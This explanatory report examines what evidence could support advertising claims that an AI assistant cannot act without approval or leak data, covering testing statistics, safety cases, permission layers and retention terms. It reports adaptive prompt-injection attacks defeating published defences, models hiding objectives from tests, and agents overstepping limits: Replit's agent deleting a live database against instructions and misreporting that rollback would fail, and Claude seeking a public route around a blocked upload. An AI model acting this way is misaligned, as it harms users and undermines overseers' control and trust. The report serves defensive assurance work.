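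| South Korea | From publication, with 15 days to supply it on demand | 2 per cent of related sales |
| Australia | Within 21 days of a notice, though the regulator must still prove the claim false | A$50 million, or more for large companies |

A duty to test before making a claim matters most when the seller does not know whether the claim is true. Under that duty, the assistant's seller would have found the problem with links before any customer relied on the sentence. If the seller only has to support the claim when challenged, it has no legal reason to look for problems until someone complains. Requiring the test first also protects the quality of the evidence, because a company that tests after receiving an official letter knows which result it needs.

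The drawback of a duty to test first is that a seller can break the law without misleading anybody, as Rogers did. Small firms would have to pay for tests of claims that nobody doubts, and a careless firm could file a superficial test and never test again. No authority in these countries routinely reads such files before an advertisement appears, so the duty also depends on someone asking to see the results. Once someone asks, the EU and UK rules are powerful, because silence counts against the seller. An authority can also ask for evidence about the current version of the product.

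Sellers cannot always choose which of the two systems applies to them. The Competition Bureau states that the Canadian Act applies to anyone promoting a product, inside or outside Canada. If the assistant's seller uses one website for all its customers, including Canadian ones, it needs to test the claim before publishing it, even if its own country would let it wait until the claim is challenged.

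## How much can testing prove about a claim that a product cannot do something?

Canadian law requires a test before a performance claim, and recent US orders require tests that experts accept. But the US orders do not specify how many passed tests would justify saying that a product cannot do something. In principle no number would, because the next run could still produce a failure, which would refute the claim. Suppose the seller of the example assistant runs it on 1,000 emails, and it never sends a message without a click. The seller has learned that such failures are uncommon on emails like those, but not that they are impossible.

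Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe that a computer system is insecure, but no observation allows them to declare an arbitrary system secure. Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, had already argued that testing can reveal a program's ordinary bugs but cannot show that it has none, and that programmers should prove their programs correct instead.

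Testing can prove that a program cannot do something if the program can receive only a limited number of different inputs, because someone can try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. For example, an approval check might consider only which of twelve tools the model has requested and whether the employee has clicked. It would then have 24 possible inputs, and an engineer could test every one. Nobody can do this for the language model, because its input includes whatever a stranger chooses to write in an email.

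### The rule of three

A series of tests without a failure limits how high a product's failure rate can plausibly be. Suppose the assistant fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, since a higher failure rate would make such a record even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients.

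After 1,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the assistant performs 10,000 actions a day across all its customers, a 0.3 per cent rate would mean 30 failures a day. The true rate might be zero, but 1,000 runs cannot establish that. The seller would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one failure a day, and about 11 million to lower it to one a year.

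Drug developers face the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to use the rule of three, because the drug may still cause a harm that nobody observed in the trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

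For the example assistant, the value of a test depends heavily on how thoroughly the tester looks for leaks. If the test counts only messages sent without a click, a run in which a contract leaks through a web link would pass as clean. The seller could do 11 million such runs without learning whether contracts leak through links.

The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 test emails contained a prompt injection, the upper bound for emails of that kind is 3/50, or 6 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole test. Running each of those 50 emails twenty times would not justify using 3/1,000, because the rule assumes independent tests.

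### Attackers and updates

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the product will encounter in use, which is not true when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one email wording in a million gets past the assistant's safeguards. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen emails would almost certainly miss it, and an office might never receive it by chance. But an attacker who discovers the wording can use it in every email and succeed every time. The bound would still be correct for ordinary mail, but it would not apply to the attacker's emails.

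The bound also applies only to the version that the seller tested. The seller may update the assistant, or the company that hosts the language model may replace the model with a newer one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of changing systems as an open problem. After an update, the seller has to start counting again from zero unless it can show that the change did not affect what it had tested.

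### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

In 2024 researchers at Stanford and Yale tested absolute marketing claims about AI products for lawyers. LexisNexis had advertised that its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had written, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Both companies based their claims on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The claims were therefore about how the products were built, though they concerned false answers rather than harmful actions.

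Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote or collected 202 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on the place or date, for example because a later case had overruled an earlier one. Of the rest, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the tools' chat windows and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the answer said. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them in 85.4 per cent of cases.

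| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a database, so the design helped but did not prevent hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) give the same range of 17 to 33 per cent in the journal version of the study. These figures are for products from spring 2024, and models have improved greatly since then.

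LexisNexis responded that its own data suggested a much lower rate. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it also said that "linked" meant users could follow a hyperlink to check the citation. This reading makes the claim much narrower. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case existed, and many lawyers would not have understood the claim that way.

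Thomson Reuters had a better objection at first, which was that the researchers had tested the wrong tool. They had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a smaller set of documents, because the company had refused their three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" without acknowledging that the claim was about AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters then gave them access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

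Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research was about 90 per cent accurate in its own tests, which used the kinds of questions customers ask. It suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask, and noted that the product's home page had warned of occasional inaccuracies since its launch. The researchers had already acknowledged that their questions were deliberately challenging and did not measure the error rate in everyday use. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement over how often a lawyer will get a wrong answer, because only the companies know what customers ask. The disagreement matters much less to an absolute claim that the tool avoids errors, because the tool was wrong about one time in ten even in the company's own tests.

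The study also shows how hard it is for outsiders to collect many test results. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated queries, so the researchers entered every question by hand. They noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the study, and the company released a new version soon after they finished testing the old one.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

The legal questions were difficult, but they were not attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence on attacks. It examined 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence,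 more than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of known attacks but 96 per cent of the adapted attacks. Two methods that restate or mark the user's instructions let through as little as 1 per cent of the fixed set but more than 95 per cent of the adapted attacks. PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injections, did better but still let through 71 per cent of the adapted attacks. Attacks on another defence, MELON, succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attackers did not know how it worked and 95 per cent when they did.

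The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the participants collectively broke every scenario. The fixed attacks broke none, so a seller that had tested only with them would have found no failures in these scenarios.

The original tests may have been accurate, but they measured how well a defence coped with existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing cannot prove a defence robust, and that testers can at most try as hard as possible to break it and fail. They assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so their figures overstate what a casual criminal would achieve. This is a reasonable objection to predicting everyday losses from the figures, but not to using them to judge a claim that something cannot happen.

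All 12 defences relied on a language model or a trained classifier to resist or recognise the attack. None was ordinary software that refuses a tool call no matter what the model requests. The results are therefore strong evidence against a claim that an assistant "cannot be tricked", but they do not show that an attacker can get past a working approval button.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Some claims concern the model itself, for example that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues secretly. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that observing a model's behaviour cannot establish that it has no such objective. A model that conceals a goal throughout testing produces the same record as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind do not help tell them apart. This is a practical concern because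 some models can recognise when they are being tested.

Seth and Sankarapu sort claims by the kind of evidence they need. Behavioural tests observe what a model outputs, while internal evidence comes from examining the computations inside it.

| Type of claim | Behavioural tests | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified inputs | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
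| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

They accept that testing is often adequate when a claim breaks down into specific, measurable parts and the consequences of error are moderate. Their best example is Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed toolkit that checks properties such as robustness and bias against set measures.

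Supporters of behavioural testing reply that aviation and medical devices also depend on probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers in those fields understand how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate. Nobody yet has a comparable account of how advanced AI models fail. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models.

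Evidence from inside a model has limits too. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. That is impressive, but the detectors still missed 1 to 5 per cent of deceptive answers, and they required access to the model that independent testers do not usually have. Seth and Sankarapu say that methods for examining models internally are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

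Their argument is weaker against claims about the software around the model. If the permission layer reliably blocks unapproved messages, the office does not need to know whether the model has a hidden tendency to send them. Seth and Sankarapu are right that limiting what a model can do does not show what the model is like, but a safety-by-architecture claim is about what the product can do.

### Inspection and proof

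A seller can support "cannot" by examining how the product works instead of sampling what it does. The simplest method is inspection, where an engineer reads the code and checks whether any route to the harmful action avoids the barrier. For the example assistant, the engineer would list its tools and check which ones work without a click. This would turn up the link-opening tool within minutes, while a test that counted only sent messages would never reveal it.

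*Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, a review of how different engineering fields build in safety, says a key principle of cybersecurity is that a system should not depend on keeping its security mechanisms secret. A seller worried that publishing the design would help attackers can protect passwords and keys while still letting an outsider read how the approval step works. The seller should not say "cannot" if the step is safe only while nobody knows how it works.

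Formal verification gives stronger evidence than inspection. Engineers write down precisely what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. Brucker (2016) notes in *Dijkstra's Aircraft* that people have verified complete operating-system kernels, the central programs that control a computer, but that full verification is often too expensive. An approval check is a far smaller program than a kernel, but the language model is much harder to verify, partly because nobody can write a precise rule for which emails contain a trick.

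A proof covers only the claim it states, under the assumptions it states. In the contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, now a widely used encryption method, the designers of a candidate called DFC offered "provable" security against certain attacks. The *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* explains that the proofs held under a particular mathematical model, and that other researchers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher with methods outside that model. DFC's designers acknowledged that provable security was "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". Similarly, the assistant's seller could prove that no message leaves without a click and still be wrong to say that the assistant cannot act without approval.

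### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it. In the software cases that *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes, the writer divides the main claim into sub-claims, supports each with objective evidence, and explains why the evidence supports it, stating any assumptions and possible causes of failure. A claim can be negative, for example that the code does not contain a specific weakness.

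Suppose the seller of the example assistant wants to claim that "The assistant cannot send an email unless the employee has approved that email". Its threat model covers strangers who plant instructions in emails, files or web pages. It does not cover a thief at the employee's unlocked computer or a dishonest engineer working for the seller. The case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
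|---|---|---|
| The assistant can send email only through its sending tool | An engineer finds every place in the code that can use the mailbox | Another feature that sends email, such as automatic meeting invitations |
| The permission layer refuses any sending request without a click | A proof, or a test of every possible input to the check | A click that remains valid after the text or recipient changes |
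| Only the employee can produce the click | Inspection of how the click reaches the software, and attempts by skilled testers to fake one | An approval link that the assistant can open by itself |
| Customers are using the version that the engineers examined | A signed record of each release | An update that nobody checked |

If all four sub-claims are true, the assistant in the version customers have can send an email only through the sending tool, and only after the employee clicks. This holds whatever the model reads or tries to do. Testing is still useful, particularly for finding ways to fake a click, but the case does not depend on a long run of tests without failures.

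The seller could not write such a case for either of its advertised claims, because links open without a click and the text goes to an outside model host.

A safety case can still be wrong. The seller usually writes it and may leave out a way the product can fail, by mistake or to protect the claim. A neat table can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. But a critic can check each row, and one who finds a missing row can show why the conclusion does not follow. A report of 1,000 runs without a failure is much harder to challenge in this way, because it does not explain why the next run should also succeed.

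## What evidence could show that a product cannot act on its own?

A language model only produces text. What a product can do with that text depends on the tools the seller has connected, the permission layer that controls them, and the credentials they use, which are the passwords or digital keys that let software into an account. The safety case for "The assistant cannot send an email unless the employee has approved that email" would therefore still hold if the seller switched to a different model. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window could spend money if a seller connected it to a bank account, so test results for the model are weak evidence of what an assistant built on it cannot do.

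### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a supplier emails an offer, and the employee tells the example assistant to accept it.

| Step | What happens | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seller's software assembles the text the model will read: the employee's request, the supplier's email and a list of tools | Software, although an outsider wrote the email |
| 2 | The model writes a request to use the sending tool, with a recipient and a message | The model |
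| 3 | The software finds the request in the model's text and checks that it names a real tool | Software |
| 4 | The permission layer looks up the rule for that tool, which requires a click, and shows the message to the employee | Software |
| 5 | The employee clicks or refuses | The employee |
| 6 | The software passes the message to the mail service, using the credential for the employee's mailbox | Software |
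| 7 | The software adds the result to the text, and the model writes another request or a final answer | Software, then the model |

At step 2 the model can request anything, and a prompt injection in the supplier's email could change what it requests. A request to send mail has no effect until the employee clicks. But if the model requests the link-opening tool, the rule at step 4 allows it, so the software skips step 5 and opens the page on the model's request alone. A product therefore acts on its own wherever its permission layer allows a call without a person's approval.

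Many products connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, explains that a separate program can sit between an agent and its MCP tools and apply rules to each request before forwarding it. The example assistant's permission layer does the same job.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

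A seller could leave out the rule at step 4 and instead write "Always ask before sending an email" in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model would usually ask. But the instruction would just be text the model reads, like the supplier's email, and if the model tried to send an email without asking, no software would refuse the request.

Replit's AI agent, which builds software for customers, had such a failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had a written instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission. After nine days of work, it deleted the app's live production database. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also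 told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and, in a post that NDTV reproduced, called it "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He wrote that the company had started to separate development databases from production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". Replit evidently did not think a firmer instruction would be enough. The agent had been able to change live data all along, so a single request that ignored the instruction was enough to delete the database.

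Yan cites a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. Even an obedient agent may act too fast for anyone to intervene. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

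Developers can also train a model to ask for confirmation before it acts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained its agent to do this before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The agent asked in 91 per cent of the relevant test cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked before 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages and 100 per cent of financial transactions. These figures support the claim that the agent nearly always asks, but not the claim that it cannot act without asking. The system card also describes a restriction that does not depend on the model's judgement. At launch, the agent's terminal could make only certain kinds of download request.

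### What the seller would have to show

A seller can directly support the claim that a product cannot act on its own with a complete inventory, proof that every call goes through the permission layer, and enforcement outside the model. Logs and attacks by outsiders are weaker evidence because they can expose a gap but cannot show that there is none. The seller also has to repeat the checks after each update.

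The inventory lists every tool the model can request and every credential the software holds. It includes credentials because a credential may allow more than the tool that uses it does. Gmail's permission for drafts, for example, also covers sending. The inventory must also describe the product while it is running, because an agent that uses MCP can discover new tools during use. Yan points out that no central authority verifies that these tools' names and descriptions fully state what they do.

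Complete mediation, a principle of computer security since the 1970s, means that software checks every request for every protected resource. For the example assistant, an engineer would have to show that no request can reach the mail service except through the permission layer. This matters even without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design try to find alternative paths after a user denies a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it.

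The principle is also a reason to distrust remembered permissions. If the employee approves one message to a supplier and the permission layer stores this as permission to write to that supplier, nobody checks the contents of later messages.

A permission layer can check every call and still control very little if one tool can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The example assistant is easier to check because each of its tools does one narrow thing.

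Enforcement outside the model means that ordinary code applies the rule. Some developers have a second model review requests instead. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has a separate agent approve or deny actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent overreached and 99.3 per cent of invented prompt injections. They do not expect such a system to become "a source of deterministic guarantees". Yan used a model to sort tools by their consequences, such as deleting or sending, and then simulated rules that forbade each type of action. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped. A second model may make a product much safer, but the seller can still claim only that harmful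 actions are rare.

The permission layer, not the model, should write the log, because a model's account of its own actions may be wrong, as Lemkin found. For each request, the log would record the rule that applied and whether the employee clicked. The log would miss any request that bypasses the layer, so an auditor should compare it with the mail service's own list of sent messages. A single sent message with no matching click would refute the claim. Only 20 per cent of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), all of whom use coding agents, reported logging or auditing what the agents did.

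Outsiders may find gaps that the seller has overlooked. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test its models against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action. But by the rule of three, 72 separate scenarios without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model.

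This evidence applies only to the version that someone checked. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex as they were on 17 July 2026, and Anthropic published the results three weeks later. By then, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic noted could change the comparison. Before each release, the example assistant's seller could compare the new inventory with the previous one and hold back any version that adds a tool without a rule.

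Replit's documentation currently states that "Agent is not able to modify the production database", and explains that the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. But when a customer publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval, but a customer could approve a deletion the agent prepared without reading the warning. The claim also covers only the production database that Replit manages, and an app may use a different one through credentials the customer has added.

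### Whether a click means approval

Clicking to approve a request does not show that the person read or understood it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

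Anthropic also directly tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

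Anthropic published the study to justify asking users less often, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. People protecting their own files might be more careful, but they seem very unlikely to catch nearly everything.

In Yan's study, which is closer to office work, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40 per cent of the time. Twelve let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Not every approval was a mistake, because 30 of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers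 would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32 per cent. The participants spent about eight seconds on each decision.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, external services or connected tools, at 36 per cent, and the least common was reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful, since 70 per cent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

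Poor permission prompts are partly to blame. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, found that most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on one line, and that some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do.

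The example assistant's approval prompt is better than most because a finished email is easier for the employee to read than a command. The permission layer should show the actual recipient and text, not the model's summary of them, because an injected instruction could alter the message while the summary still looks harmless. Without further testing, the seller can claim only that the software waits for a click, so to claim that approval protects customers, it would also have to measure how often employees notice a bad message. It could repeat Anthropic's experiment with office workers, replacing an occasional draft with one addressed to the wrong company.

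### Approval by default

Many products let users switch off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file inside OpenAI that always allowed Codex to start another Codex session with the checks switched off. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI's agent can also, in some cases, continue automatically if the user does not reply to a request for feedback.

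If users can turn off approval requests, the claim "It cannot act without your approval" depends on a setting. An employee who clicked "don't ask again" in March has, in a sense, approved every email the assistant sends in June, but few buyers would understand the claim that way. The seller could require approval each time, or state in the claim that customers can turn this requirement off.

The seller can also change the default. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began running new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, unless the user had chosen another setting. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. A buyer who read in July that Claude Code asks before each action would have been wrong by September, even without changing any settings.

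Anthropic has a good argument that the change makes users safer. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting live data, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. People may choose auto mode for different kinds of work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. But even if auto mode is safer, a seller that adopts it can no longer claim that the product cannot act without the user's approval, because a model gives most of the approvals.

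### Testing "It cannot act without your approval"

The example assistant needs a click only to send mail, so the claim that it cannot act on its own is true only if nothing else it does counts as acting. A buyer who thinks of acting as changing something might not count reading mail. Writing a draft does change the mailbox, though the employee can delete the draft.

Opening a link is harder to dismiss, because it sends a request to a computer that someone else runs. The operator can see that a visit took place, and the computer may act on the request. Some websites confirm a subscription or accept an invitation as soon as anyone opens a link in an email. If a stranger sends such a link and the assistant opens it, the employee's company may be signed up for something without anyone there clicking a button. The address can also carry confidential text out of the company.

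OpenAI's rules for Codex also treat network access as an action. In the default mode that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the agent can read files and run local commands inside its sandbox, but it needs the user's approval for even a routine network call. The seller of the example assistant would have difficulty arguing that opening a web page is not an action when a leading developer requires permission for it.

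The claim is therefore false. The seller could instead say, "It cannot send an email until you click Send on the finished message. It reads your mail and files, writes drafts and opens web links without asking." The safety case for sending supports the first sentence, as long as no setting removes the click, and the inventory supports the second. The new wording uses "click" instead of "approval" because the permission layer can verify a click but not whether the employee read the message. If the product relied only on a model trained to ask for approval, the seller would need wording closer to that of OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, which lists user confirmations among several safeguards and warns that these "don't eliminate all risks".

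The seller could also change the product to fit a stronger claim. It could require a click for every link, but if the assistant opened 200 links a day and each decision took eight seconds, the employee would spend almost half an hour a day on prompts and would soon stop reading them. In the part of Yan's study where participants set rules in advance, "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered without prompting anyone. Removing the link-opening tool would also add no prompts, and the seller could then truthfully write "It cannot send an email or open a web page until you click".

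## What evidence could show that a product cannot leak data?

The example assistant sends the text it works on to an outside model host, so the second sentence of its advertisement, "Your data cannot leave your company", would be false even if the assistant could not send mail or open a web page without a click. To find out what the seller could truthfully promise, a buyer has to ask who might get the data, and how.

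### Three kinds of leak

A provider may keep or reuse customers' data. The example assistant has two providers, the seller and the model host, and both handle readable text. Evidence about this kind of leak comes from contracts and retention settings, or from a design that prevents the provider from reading the text.

Even if both providers delete every copy on schedule, an attacker may extract data through the product, for example with a prompt injection that uses the link-opening tool. The evidence therefore has to be about the assistant's tools and the software that controls them.

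A model may also repeat its training data, because models memorise some passages word for word. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, notes that the New York Times alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's models can output exact copies of its articles. If a host trained a model on an office's contracts, a stranger using the same model might obtain a passage from one without access to the office's mailbox. A buyer could test for this by planting an invented phrase in a file and later trying to get the model to complete it. If the model did so, that would prove the leak, but a failed attempt would not rule one out, because a different question might still produce the phrase. A record of what the host used for training is therefore better evidence.

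### Where one contract goes

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's contract and draft a reply, and the model host applies the standard terms in OpenAI's developer documentation. Those terms cover companies that build products on OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other firms' software.

| Where the text goes | Why | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own file store | The original is there | Until the company deletes it |
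| The seller's servers | The software fetches the contract and builds the model's prompt | The seller decides, and its advertisement gives no period |
| The host's processors | The model reads the text | While the model works, though an encrypted cache of its calculations can last 24 hours |
| The host's abuse-monitoring logs | The host looks for misuse | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it |
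| The host's record of the exchange | The software can continue the conversation later | At least 30 days, unless the seller switches storage off |
| The host's file storage and search index, if the seller uses them | The assistant can search the contract again | Until the seller deletes it |
| Any outside service connected as a tool | The tool needs the text to do its job | That service decides |
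| The employee's mailbox | The assistant saves its draft | Until the employee deletes it |
| The recipient's mailbox | The employee clicks Send | The recipient decides |
| A website | The assistant opens an address containing some of the text | The website's operator decides |

With the contract, the company is still at the second row. A buyer can confirm this without technical work by asking for the seller's list of subprocessors (the other companies that handle its customers' data), which should include the model host.

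Promises about location can also mislead. OpenAI lets approved customers choose the region where it stores their content. But in seven of the ten regions it lists, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, it does not guarantee that the model will process the content there too. If a seller relied on this setting to advertise "Your data stays in the UK", the setting would support that claim only for the stored copy.

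### What the retention terms promise

"Not used for training" and "zero data retention" are separate promises. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. This protects against a model repeating a contract, but it does not cover storage. The customer in these terms is the assistant's seller, not the office using it. If the seller opted in, or trained its own model on its customers' files, the office's contracts would end up in a model without OpenAI breaking its promise.

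Under zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep prompts or answers after it has processed a request. Customers need OpenAI's approval, and the promise has exceptions:

- Some functions are not eligible. If the seller uploads the contract to OpenAI's file storage, the copy stays there until someone deletes it, even with zero retention switched on.
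- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image it flags for human review.
- OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep content that its software flags as a possible violation, and staff may read it.
- Outside services that the seller connects follow their own terms.

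Retention terms can also change quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, including for businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone submits hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. By default no employee can read the stored text, but approved reviewers may look at flagged conversations, and the system logs each access. In September the company announced a system that would let customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and offered eligible customers zero retention on its strongest generally available models until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default. A seller who accurately claimed zero retention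 for an assistant in May could have been making a false claim by July if it had moved the assistant to one of these models.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how automated systems would check the stored data and send warnings to the customer's own staff. OpenAI is testing a similar design, in which the customer either stores the content or holds the only keys to it. These designs turn part of a policy claim into a construction claim because, unlike Zoom, a provider without the key cannot read the stored copy. They do not protect the text while the model processes it.

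### The order to keep deleted chats

A provider may also have to break its own deletion schedule. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in their copyright lawsuits against the company. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but while the order lasted it kept copies of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted and could no longer see.

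According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access it.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named.

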